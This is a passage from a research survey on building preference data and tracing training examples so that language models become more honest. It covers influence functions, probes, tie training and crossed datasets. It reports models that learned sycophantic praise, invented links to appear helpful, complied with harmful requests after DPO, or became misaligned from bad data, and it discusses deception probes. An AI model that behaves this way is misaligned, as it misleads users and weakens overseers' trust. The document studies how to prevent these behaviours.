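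Jagadeesh and colleagues favour an explanation based on character. If one underlying tendency influences many kinds of good behaviour, strengthening it in health conversations should also affect coding. They looked for signs of this in OpenAI models' scores on many alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.107, although a single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. So the behaviours have something in common, but the connection is weak, and honesty could easily improve less than the others.

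A lie detector may have no comparable tendency to build on. Lying was among the weakest features when researchers made pairs of features compete, and the 12 settings may not have enough in common for a model to treat them as one thing. Poor labels would make this worse. Researchers could test the effect of labels by training detectors only on lies with strong evidence that the model believed otherwise. *Did you lie?* has released 13 models built to provide that evidence.

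## Tracing a learned behaviour to particular training examples

The experiments on honesty and conduct changed whole datasets at a time. A developer whose model has learned an unwanted behaviour would rather know which of several hundred thousand examples caused it. Data attribution estimates, for each example, how the model would behave if the developer had trained it without that example.

Measuring exactly how a training example affected a model's behaviour requires retraining the model without it, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of examples. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from the model's gradients or activations, or by having another model read the data.

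### Estimating what one example did

Influence functions use gradients. They come from statistics, where they help to find outliers. The idea is to give one example slightly more weight in the loss and calculate how the trained model would shift. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the effect of example i on any quantity f that depends on the model's weights:

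influence of i on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and ∇f is the direction in which changing the weights raises f fastest. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The sharper the curve, the less a single example can shift the weights in that direction. Removing one of n examples changes f by about −1/n times that example's influence.

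Suppose a model learns only how many words to write, from answers of 10, 20, 30 and 100 words. If the loss is half the squared error, the model learns the average, 40, and H is 1. The influence of the longest answer is 100 − 40 = 60, so the formula predicts that removing it would shorten the model's answers by 60/4 = 15 words, to 25. They would actually shorten to 20 words, the average of the other three. The formula gives the right direction but underestimates the effect, because it extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to complete removal. This error is negligible when someone removes one example among thousands, but it can matter again when they remove thousands at once.

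For the simple reward model with weights on honesty and length, the influence of a training pair on the score gap in a test pair is

(1 − σ(w·Δφᵢ)) Δφ_test · H⁻¹ Δφᵢ

The pattern is easier to see without H. A test pair with a short honest answer and a long lie might have differences in honesty and length of (1, −1), and a training pair with a subtle lie and a longer honest answer might have differences of (0.5, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Because this is negative, the training pair makes the model worse on the test pair, even though its label is correct and a person checking the data would find nothing wrong with it.

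In a large network, H is too big to calculate, so every practical method approximates it. The gradients are also large, so Min and colleagues compressed each one from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compressing the gradients took 11 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds.

Activation methods start from a direction in the model's activations that represents a behaviour, then score each example by how far it lies along that direction. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are such directions for character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector is the average activation for responses that show the trait minus the average for responses that don't. Screening data involves measuring how far a training example's activations differ from the base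 model's along that vector. SFT similarly compares the examples with the model's own responses. The textbook reports that this screening catches examples that filters based on language models miss.

Those filters, or judges, are the simplest method. A language model scores every example against a description of the behaviour. It needs no access to the trained model, but its scores are only a guess at what that model would learn, and it would probably approve the pair with the subtle lie. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods can give an incomplete view of the data's influence.

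All of these scores are predictions. To test them, researchers remove the flagged examples, retrain from the same starting point and check whether the behaviour has weakened. They also need to compare the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random, since less training can weaken a behaviour whichever examples are missing.

### Harmful answers in OLMo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) ran this test on a fault nobody had planted. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo 2 7B, whose preference data and intermediate versions are public. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but when the request ended with "no more than 50 words", it complied 95% of the time.

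The researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that only the DPO version complied with, and only when a formatting instruction was present. For each request, they ran both versions' responses through the SFT model and subtracted the refusal's average activations from the harmful answer's. They averaged these 150 differences to get their probe. They then subtracted the rejected response's average activations from the accepted response's for each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference pointed in the probe's direction.

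| Change to the preference data before retraining | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe did better than a gradient method and a judge, but both did better than the probe with the smallest number of pairs removed. The probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

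Swapping a pair's labels should reduce a behaviour more than removing the pair does, even if every label was right. Removal only takes the pair's difference, Δφ, out of training, while swapping replaces it with −Δφ. The 78% alone therefore doesn't show that the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs, though Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that it does.

The pairs themselves are better evidence. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complies with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected response refuses. But GPT-4o chose the accepted responses by scoring them against a rubric, so the labels may match the rubric and still be wrong for a developer who wants refusals. Some labels are also matters of taste, such as the one for a top-five pair about a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In a pair at the bottom of the ranking, the accepted response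 refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

Swapping also slightly lowered the model's mathematics score, which suggests that some of the swapped pairs had been useful for training. Swapping would be riskier in honesty data. A method for finding the cause of a length bias could flag the pair with the subtle lie and the longer honest answer, and swapping that pair's labels would reward the lie.

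The 84% result also needs some caution. If the 20 models contributed equally, dropping every pair that involves any of the four chosen models would remove over a third of the data, while dropping the top 30,000 pairs removes 8%. The researchers also tried four ways of choosing the models, and each picked a different set, so some of the reduction may come from reporting the best of the four results.

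### Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (June 2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire tried to predict, before training a model, what it would learn. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features, many of which a person can interpret. For each preference pair, they recorded which features were more active in the preferred response than in the rejected one, and grouped features that tended to occur together. They predicted that DPO would strengthen the groups that were more common in preferred responses. Their comparison is much like the subtraction that DPO performs, but it uses features that people can name.

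The predictions were tested by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs from the OLMo project. They accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 58%, perhaps because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

These are impressive figures, but the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the figures say little about transfer.

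Two of the habits they found are close to dishonesty. When users sent profound-sounding nonsense about physics, the model trained on Dolci praised them, whereas the earlier version had answered neutrally. Scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed, so those tests would have missed this. The model also added many more links when users asked for help with sensitive topics, and nearly all were invented. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plainer account of the same work, says the model had learned to appear helpful. The researchers also found pairs that rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which no one would think to test for.

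Finding these habits was easier than preventing them. Bhalla and colleagues tried filtering the data, subtracting a feature's score from the reward, shifting the model's activations during training, and adding inoculation prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour. Of four such habits, only the invented links became clearly less common, and they were still more common than before DPO. Physics sycophancy also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

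Penalising sycophancy in general returned the model's sycophancy to roughly its level before DPO, which was already high. Stronger penalties lowered the model's accuracy without making it less sycophantic. The preference data contained few clearly sycophantic examples outside physics, so the penalty had little to act on.

Planted habits were much easier to remove than habits that arose naturally, so success on planted examples is a poor guide to success on natural ones. The researchers rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins, and the trained model then brought up goblins in about half of its replies. All four methods greatly reduced these mentions. Most also reduced planted overconfidence, although filtering out individual tokens worked less well for traits that affect a whole response. Goodfire is building these methods into a commercial product, which is a reason to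 want an independent test.

### When removing the flagged examples changes little

Rosser and Lee reported a much more discouraging result in 2026. They fine-tuned a pre-SFT version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples from the model's SFT data. They tried to remove seven behaviours: bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

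Researchers ranked the examples for each behaviour with a gradient method, an activation method, a probe and a judge. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with random removal. For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

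The methods did work in a test where the researchers knew which examples were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary chats, and had each method choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Bad examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | None | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
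| Gradient method | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| By known source | 6,000 | 0.0% |

The gradient method removed more of the bad examples than the activation method, but left about twice as much misalignment. Counting the bad examples a method catches therefore can't replace retraining the model and measuring the misalignment that remains.

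Removing training examples affects narrow and broad behaviours differently, partly because fewer examples teach a narrow behaviour. If 100 examples teach a behaviour, removing the 2,500 with the highest influence scores can easily remove them all. If 10,000 examples each teach it a little, at least 7,500 remain. Those that remain also have more effect than before, because training steps are larger for examples the model hasn't yet learned to predict. Influence scores don't account for this increase because they estimate each example's effect separately.

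Rosser and Lee also suspect that SFT didn't teach most of these behaviours. The model may have already associated them with being an assistant, so any training that made it act like one would bring them out. When they trained it only on coding problems, it still leaned liberal and presented both sides. Refusal did not increase in that experiment, but it returned when they added back the examples that the probe and the judge had flagged, which is good evidence that specific examples taught it.

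This explanation fits validating feelings less well. Other tests suggested that SFT had taught the model this behaviour, yet filtering still failed. Filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers started from an earlier version of the model, before a stage of training that already included assistant-like data.

Readers of the post raised several objections. One reader had Claude quickly try to replicate the most surprising experiment, in which removing all the bold formatting from the training examples had not reduced the model's use of bold. In the replication, removing it from the right data did reduce the model's use of bold, and the commenter believed that the original experiment had removed it only from coding data. The untrained model also used bold 69% of the time in the replication and 29% in the original. The commenter warned that the replication might also have flaws.

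Another reader suggested that the text contains many small signs of a persona, too scattered to identify and filter out, but wasn't sure how to disprove this. A third pointed out that the model had already been trained on data much like the SFT set before the experiment began, which was why the researchers had repeated some of their tests on the earlier version.

The small scale is another weakness. The fine-tuned model gave usable assistant answers only about half the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. One apparent success, for ethical frameworks, came from a retrained model that had barely learned to act as an assistant. A behaviour can disappear after retraining because the training went badly, so researchers need to check unrelated behaviours too.

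This study conflicts less with Goodfire's than it first seems to. Goodfire reduced a failure to refuse, and refusal was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. Refusals may be unusually easy to trace, because they are distinctive and come from a recognisable set of examples.

Honest behaviour could come from a few training examples or from many. The stock confession that GPT-4.1 repeated after self-report fine-tuning probably came from a small, identifiable set of dialogues. If training on health conversations can strengthen a model's general tendency to say what it believes, that tendency is more likely to depend on thousands of examples that never mention honesty.

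### Changing how much each pair counts

Removing pairs is crude because each one either stays or goes. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet instead gave each preference pair its own weight. They wanted a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B to rely less on length and formatting. They tested it on RM-Bench, whose parts differ in whether style favours the right answer, the wrong one or neither.

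They first estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected each part of the benchmark. To do this, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model and calculated

susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is a copy's loss on one part of the benchmark, ℓ is its loss on the training pair, L is its average loss on all the training pairs, and Cov is the covariance across the copies. If copies that do unusually well on the pair also do well on the benchmark, the susceptibility is negative, which means that giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. This is a close relative of an influence function, but it uses a cloud of nearby models instead of the Hessian.

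The researchers then chose a target, such as a higher loss where style helps and a lower loss where it hurts, and calculated the smallest change in the training pairs' weights that should produce it. About 5% of the pairs ended up with negative weights, so the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs. They also tried a finer target that treated five kinds of question separately.

| Accuracy of the reward model | Original weights | Simple target | Finer target |
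|---|---|---|---|
| Style favours the right answer | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Style favours the wrong answer | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate test | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, the reward model's accuracy rose by 14.2 points where style had been misleading and fell by 14.0 points where it had been helping. The model relied less on style, but it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when their style was the same. A similar result in honesty training would mean that the training had removed a spurious cue without teaching honesty.

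The simple target also had a side effect. On safe requests that a model should answer rather than refuse, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% where style favoured the right answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal, because a correction against length would penalise them. They found 2,112 such pairs, with an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 across all pairs. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, accuracy fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the main improvement remained. The attribution is convincing because they identified a cause in the data and confirmed it by retraining.

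Weights calculated for the 9B model also worked on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, but they helped a Llama model much less. The calculation took about 2,000 hours on high-end chips. RM-Bench was both the target and the main measure of success, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test.

A similar correction for honesty would need a benchmark in which honesty and the suspected cue favour different answers. Designers might also use susceptibilities to decide which ties to add.

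### Tracing sycophancy and dishonesty

Most of this evidence concerns refusals, formatting and style. No published study seems to have traced lying to particular training examples and then retrained the model without them, though sycophancy has had more attention.

Min and colleagues switched about 4% of the labels in a set of 15,000 preference pairs to favour the more sycophantic response. They then calculated each pair's influence on a reward model's loss over 171 trusted pairs, in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective. The influence scores identified the switched labels with an AUROC of 0.711. The same method reached 0.80 for labels switched to favour longer answers, while other ways of scoring the examples reached about 0.6. Sycophancy is probably harder to detect because whether agreement is flattery depends on the context.

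The researchers also applied the length version to the original data. People judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. But 38 of the suspicious pairs had correct labels, so automatically switching the labels on all 100 would have made those 38 wrong. The source of the trusted pairs also matters, since AUROC fell to 0.620 when they came from a different dataset.

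Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in three open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. On three benchmarks, the models already showed at least 92% as much sycophancy after SFT as they did after preference training. This would help explain why Bhalla and colleagues had so little effect on general sycophancy when they changed the preference stage.

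Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One, giving up a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent before fine-tuning and present in every fine-tuned model. But Yang and colleagues found high rates of something similar even before fine-tuning. Models at that stage often handle conversations badly, so the disagreement may come from how each team measured the behaviour.

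Yang and colleagues also scored each training dataset by how strongly it activated a sycophantic direction, which they computed as the difference in activations between answers that agreed with a user's stated opinion and answers that disagreed. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. But preferred responses also scored higher than rejected ones, so preference training was pushing the models toward sycophancy too. The researchers say these scores don't establish a cause, and they did not retrain any model without the suspect datasets.

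That test would be useful because the direction may partly measure cheerfulness. The highest-scoring datasets contained many words such as "glad" and "fun" and often described named people, while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. A direction for dishonesty could similarly measure friendliness if it came from pairs whose lies were all friendlier than their honest answers. It would then flag warm, truthful examples for removal.

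## Building pairs that differ only in honesty

Designers who write their own pairs can decide in advance what the two answers share, which is easier than tracing a spurious cue after training. Most methods for doing this come from work on general answer quality. Some can be used for honesty with small changes, but at least one would backfire.

### Rewriting one answer into the other

The most direct way to make two answers alike is to write one by editing the other. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLAIR, a method that automates this. The model in training answers a prompt, and a stronger model makes small improvements to the answer. The original then serves as the bad example in the pair and the revision as the good one. In one case, the revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and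 keeps the answer's outline.

GPT-4 Turbo revised outputs from Llama 3 8B, the model being trained, to make 32,000 pairs. On average, 43% of the distinct tokens in a pair appeared in both halves. In a comparison dataset, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote the good half from scratch, the figure was 24%.

Training on the revisions raised Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by as much as 7.65 percentage points. Training on the comparison dataset lowered the score with all four preference losses tested. The same strong model produced the good answers in both datasets, so the extra differences between the paired answers in the comparison dataset probably caused the drop. But these figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints in each run, and the gap was smaller on a later version of the test.

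The choice of loss also mattered. The gain of 7.65 points came from APO-zero, a loss that the same researchers designed, while DPO gained at most 0.55 points from the same pairs. On the later version of the test, the gains were much closer, at 5.95 points for APO-zero and 5.05 for DPO. DPO may struggle partly because the two answers in each CLAIR pair are so alike. *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies such similarity as an important cause of likelihood displacement, in which training makes both answers less likely.

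Suppose a model answers "Saturn" with probability 0.9 and "Jupiter" with probability 0.05, and training changes these to 0.6 and 0.01. The ratio between them has risen from 18 to 60, so the DPO loss has fallen, even though the chance of some third answer has risen from 0.05 to 0.39. APO-zero scores the two answers separately:

−σ(r(good)) + σ(r(bad))

where r is the term β log(π/π₀) from the DPO loss. If both answers became extremely unlikely, this loss would end up back where it started. The DPO loss could keep falling as long as the bad answer fell faster. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) was still looking for versions of DPO without this weakness. Changing "Saturn" to "Jupiter" is about as small as an edit can be, so anyone who trains on such pairs should track the probability of the honest answer itself as well as the gap.

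In CLAIR, the better answer in each pair is always the one GPT-4 Turbo revised, so traces of its phrasing also predict the label. To avoid this in honesty data, one model could write all the answers, turning honest answers into lies in half of the pairs and lies into honest answers in the other half.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues leave open how much a revision should change. *DCRM* (2025) rates pairs after they are built by comparing the gap in quality between the two answers with the distance between them. It measures distance by the number of token edits and by the difference in the probability the model assigns to each answer. It measures quality with a reward model, which would be a poor measure of sincerity. Designers who already know which answer is the lie could use the distance alone.

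In the extreme case, the two answers in a pair have identical wording. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) builds 306 such pairs, in which the same truncated fact follows an instruction to be honest in one example and deceptive in the other, and uses 80% of them to train deception probes. The identical wording removes every cue from the answer, so the probes can learn only from the instruction, which was the problem with earlier probes of this kind.

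### Counterfactual and neutral pairs

Editing can also produce pairs that teach a model what to ignore. Crome, a method introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), trains reward models on both kinds of pair. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites an existing answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, so it is known which answer in the pair is better.

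Srivastava and colleagues make neutral pairs by taking two answers to one question and attaching them to an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the new question, so they label the pair a tie. The two answers still differ in length, layout and tone, and the reward model learns not to reward those differences.

A reward model based on Gemma 2 9B scored 87.8% on RewardBench after this training, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning, while the score on ordinary chat stayed at about 98%. The neutral pairs helped, since every version that included them did better than the version with only the rewritten pairs.

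Simple paraphrases also make neutral pairs, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and that a paraphrasing model's style changes may not resemble those in real use.

The unrelated-question trick would backfire with honesty. "Jupiter has the most known moons" is irrelevant to a question about bread, but it is still a lie if the model believes otherwise. Labelling it a tie with "Saturn has the most known moons" would teach the reward model to disregard the lie, so the trick is safe only when both answers are equally honest. Crome's rewritten pairs also need a change, because telling a model to damage an answer's factual accuracy changes whether the answer is true, not whether the answering model believes it.

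Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use rewrites only to decide how much each existing pair should count. Simple rules change the surface of the preferred answer, for example its formatting or stock phrases, and keep its content. If the reward model's score gap then shifts a lot, or its preference flips, the pair gets less weight:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average shift plus a penalty for flips. The program recalculates s throughout training, because a pair that is harmless at first can become a problem as the model starts to rely on a cue. Scores that Liu and colleagues calculated once, before training, made the reward model worse than no reweighting.

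A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% on the part of RM-Bench where style favours the wrong answer. That is no better than guessing, so style still cancelled out any ability the model had to judge quality. Its accuracy also rose from 74.4% to 78.2% on the middle part of the benchmark, which is more encouraging.

Reweighting can't supply counterexamples that a dataset lacks. If every honest answer hedges, every pair depends on that cue, and giving all the pairs less weight mostly slows training. Applying the rules to honesty data would also require care, because removing "I'm not sure" from an answer changes what its author claims to believe.

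### Why a tie weakens a cue

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy for the spurious weights in their theory. Designers take pairs of equally good responses that differ in other ways, choose the "winner" of each pair at random, and add the pairs to the ordinary data without changing the loss.

One might expect random labels to teach nothing. To see why they do, suppose two answers are equally honest but differ by d in some cue, such as length, and the reward model has weight w on that cue. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

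−½ [ log σ(wd) + log σ(−wd) ]

and its gradient with respect to w is

½ tanh(wd/2) · d

The function tanh has the same sign as its input, so this gradient has the same sign as w. Training moves against the gradient, so it always moves w towards zero. The weight on honesty does not change because the honesty difference is zero.

In the earlier example, one training step gave length a weight of 0.4. Suppose the next pair is a tie in which one answer is longer by 1, and a coin flip decides which answer is preferred. If the coin picks the longer answer, the weight rises by 0.40. If it picks the shorter one, the weight falls by 0.60, because the model gave that result a lower probability. On average, the weight falls by 0.10. Once the weight reaches zero, the rise and the fall are the same size, so the average change is zero.

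Under simplifying assumptions, Moya and colleagues calculate how far ties shrink the spurious weights. If a share α of the data consists of ordinary pairs, the weights shrink to at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)τ)

of their former size, where λ is the mean squared difference in the cue within ordinary pairs and τ is the same for ties. With 30% ties that differ as much as ordinary pairs do, the limit is 70%. If the squared difference is five times as large in the ties, the limit is 32%, so a designer should look for ties with a strong contrast.

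The hotel experiment shows the same effect. Training on ties raised the small Llama model's accuracy from 64% to 87% when the irrelevant details pointed to the worse hotel, and from 74% to 83% when they were uncorrelated with quality. Accuracy on the original kind of data stayed at 92%. When the ties differed little in those details, accuracy in the first case reached only 77%, so the gain didn't come just from having more data. *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* gives the share of ties as 30%, but its notation, read literally, implies 70%.

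Designers can instead add pairs in which the cue counts against the better answer, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Each of these pairs reduces the model's reliance on the cue more than a tie does, but the effect doesn't stop when that reliance reaches zero, so the model can learn to disfavor the cue. Designers also have to know which cue to target, whereas ties reduce reliance on any cue that differs between the two answers, including cues nobody has thought of.

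However, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarisation worse. Versions of DPO that assign ties a separate probability avoided this decline. Moya and colleagues chose ties that differed in details known to be irrelevant, whereas everyday ties may differ in many features that are useful for the task.

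For honesty, the safest ties are two honest answers with different wording. Ties between two lies are riskier because some developers fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before running DPO, which would train it to imitate the "winning" lie. With DPO alone, these ties are valid in theory, because DPO uses only the difference between the two responses.

The two answers also have to be equally honest, and someone has to judge whether they are. In reply to readers, one of the tie-training researchers accepted that the method can't do better than the best available judge. If a careful judge and a hasty one are both misled by the same warm tone, random labels on the pairs they call ties won't reveal their mistake.

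### Choosing which ties to add

The gradient also shows that some ties have almost no effect. If the model already gives both answers the same score, tanh is zero and the model learns nothing from the tie. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs first, use it to score a pool of ties, and keep those with the largest score gaps. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

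They tested this on the hotels and on a set of safety data in which they had added more emojis to most of the safe answers. They made each tie by removing every emoji from a safe answer and pairing the result with the original. The table gives accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong answer.

| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
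| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. A method based on influence functions did no better, even though it takes more compute and uses more information.

A large score gap doesn't guarantee that a tie helps. Suppose the model has a weight of 0.4 on length and 0.1 on hedging, and the longer answer in a tie is the one that doesn't hedge. The longer answer scores 0.3 higher. The average step lowers the length weight by 0.07 but raises the hedging weight by the same amount. Ties in which length and hedging vary independently avoid this.

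Selecting the ties with the largest score gaps would also collect pairs that the designers wrongly judged equally honest. A large gap may come from the model's reliance on a cue, or it may reflect a real difference in honesty between the two answers. A person should therefore read the selected pairs before training. The method also assumes that a pool of good ties already exists, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to build one.

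### One answer in eight versions

Suppose a designer has 400 honest example answers and 400 dishonest ones. Hedging appears in 360 of the honest answers (90%) and 40 of the dishonest ones (10%). Because half of all the answers are honest and half are hedged, the correlation between honesty and hedging equals the difference between the two rates, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Crossing the features removes this correlation. The designer makes 100 examples of each combination of honest or dishonest, hedged or plain, and short or long. Half of the honest answers and half of the dishonest ones are then hedged, so the correlation between hedging and honesty is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Length is uncorrelated with honesty for the same reason.

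Balancing length and hedging separately would not be enough. If the honest answers were either long and hedged or short and plain, and the lies were either long and plain or short and hedged, neither feature alone would correlate with honesty, but the two together would predict it perfectly. Using equal numbers of answers for all eight combinations of honesty, length and hedging prevents this.

The simplest way to fill the cells is to take 100 questions and write each one out eight times. For a model that answers "Saturn" when asked neutrally which planet has the most known moons, the versions could be these:

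| Honesty | Hedging | Length | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Plain | Short | Saturn has the most known moons. |
| Honest | Hedged | Short | As far as I know, Saturn has the most known moons. |
| Honest | Plain | Long | Saturn has the most known moons. Most of them are small, and astronomers found many by comparing telescope images taken at different times. |
| Honest | Hedged | Long | As far as I know, Saturn has the most known moons. Most of them are small, and astronomers found many by comparing telescope images taken at different times. |
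| Dishonest | Plain | Short | Jupiter has the most known moons. |
| Dishonest | Hedged | Short | As far as I know, Jupiter has the most known moons. |
| Dishonest | Plain | Long | Jupiter has the most known moons. Most of them are small, and astronomers found many by comparing telescope images taken at different times. |
| Dishonest | Hedged | Long | As far as I know, Jupiter has the most known moons. Most of them are small, and astronomers found many by comparing telescope images taken at different times. |

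For preference training, pairing each of the four honest answers with each of the four lies gives 16 pairs per question. Pairing the honest answers with each other gives six more pairs, which are ties. A hundred questions yield 1,600 ordinary pairs and 600 ties.

The wording of the hedge matters. "Maybe Jupiter" is a milder lie than a flat "Jupiter", so that hedge changes the size of the honesty difference. If it halves the difference, hedging is still balanced on average across the 16 pairs, but it now correlates with the size of the difference. The formula for correlation leakage then predicts that the model will learn a negative weight on hedging, a quarter the size of its weight on honesty. "As far as I know" avoids this problem because it is a claim about what the speaker believes, and that claim is also false in the dishonest version.

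Some cells are hard to fill with natural text. People who want to be believed seldom hedge, which is why the original data had only 40 hedged lies. A hedged lie such as "As far as I know, Jupiter has the most known moons" also reads like an honest mistake. A model asked for a long lie will probably invent supporting details, so longer answers will contain more falsehoods. To prevent this, the extra sentence in the table is true of both planets. A plain honest answer is easy to write about Saturn but impossible for a question on which the model is unsure, because leaving out the doubt would misstate its belief.

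*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses a smaller version of the same idea to train probes. Its true statements include both "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa", so a probe can't use the word "not" as a sign of a lie. In other examples, the honest answer is "Yes" to some questions and "No" to others.

Crossing many cues soon becomes impractical because each one doubles the number of cells. Crossing honesty with six cues would take 128 cells, leaving about six examples per cell in a dataset of 800. A reasonable compromise is to cross the two or three cues most likely to cause trouble and use varied ties for the rest.

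### What crossing cannot settle

The eight answers about Saturn are flawed because the honest ones are also true. The designer therefore needs some questions that the model sincerely answers wrong, and Li and colleagues' experiment with very hard questions suggests that including them helps. These questions should avoid subjects where an error could hurt someone, because training on them rewards the model for false statements.

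The designer has to find out what the model believes before writing any answers. They should ask each question several times in neutral wording and drop any that the model answers inconsistently. Training can change the model's beliefs, so it makes sense to ask the questions again afterwards.

Another option is to put the facts in the prompt. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 paired answers this way. In one example, the system prompt records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Researchers don't have to guess whether the model has the relevant facts, because the prompt contains them. But the truthful answer in this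 example also reports a problem. A dataset full of such cases could teach a model to report problems whether or not there are any, so the dataset would need about as many cases in which nothing went wrong.

Judging by the confession experiments, the source of the falsehoods seems to matter less than whether the model disbelieves them. The model being trained can write the lies itself when asked, which also prevents it from using authorship to tell the lies from the honest answers. Its sincere mistakes don't belong in the dishonest half of the pairs, because rejecting them would penalise honest answers.

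The situations should include pressure to lie, since a model has little to learn from cases where it would have been honest anyway. Prompts with each kind of pressure, and prompts with none, should come with both honest and dishonest answers. Otherwise, the model can use the pressure as a cue, as the lie detectors may have done. Naming honesty as the goal in the prompt might also help, though similar prompts had mixed effects in confession training.

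Designers should base the labels on how they built each pair and check those labels against the model's neutral answers. If a dataset relies on labellers instead, lies they miss can become preferred examples.

The evidence for these recommendations is very uneven. In the table, "other qualities" means researchers tested the idea on something like helpfulness or choosing hotels.

| Recommendation | Tested on | Main gap |
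|---|---|---|
| Write one answer by lightly editing the other | Other qualities | Displacement may be worse for one-word edits |
| Use one author and edit in both directions | Untested | No comparison in honesty training |
| Use a loss that scores the good answer separately | Other qualities | Large gain on only one version of the test |
| Reweight pairs that depend on a surface cue | Other qualities | Removing a hedge can change the claim |
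| Add ties between equally honest answers | Other qualities | Small models and artificial cues |
| Choose the ties with the largest score gaps | Other qualities | Some may not be real ties |
| Cross honesty with hedging and length | Untested | Adding one missing cell often failed for lying |
| Label answers by the model's belief | Honesty | One model |
| Use falsehoods that the model disbelieves | Honesty | One model, with a loss of accuracy |
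| Include pressure to lie | Honesty | No clean comparison with and without it |
| Give honest and dishonest answers the same pressures | Untested | Only indirect evidence from lie detectors |
| Name honesty in the training prompt | Honesty | Effects in both directions |

### Checks on the finished dataset

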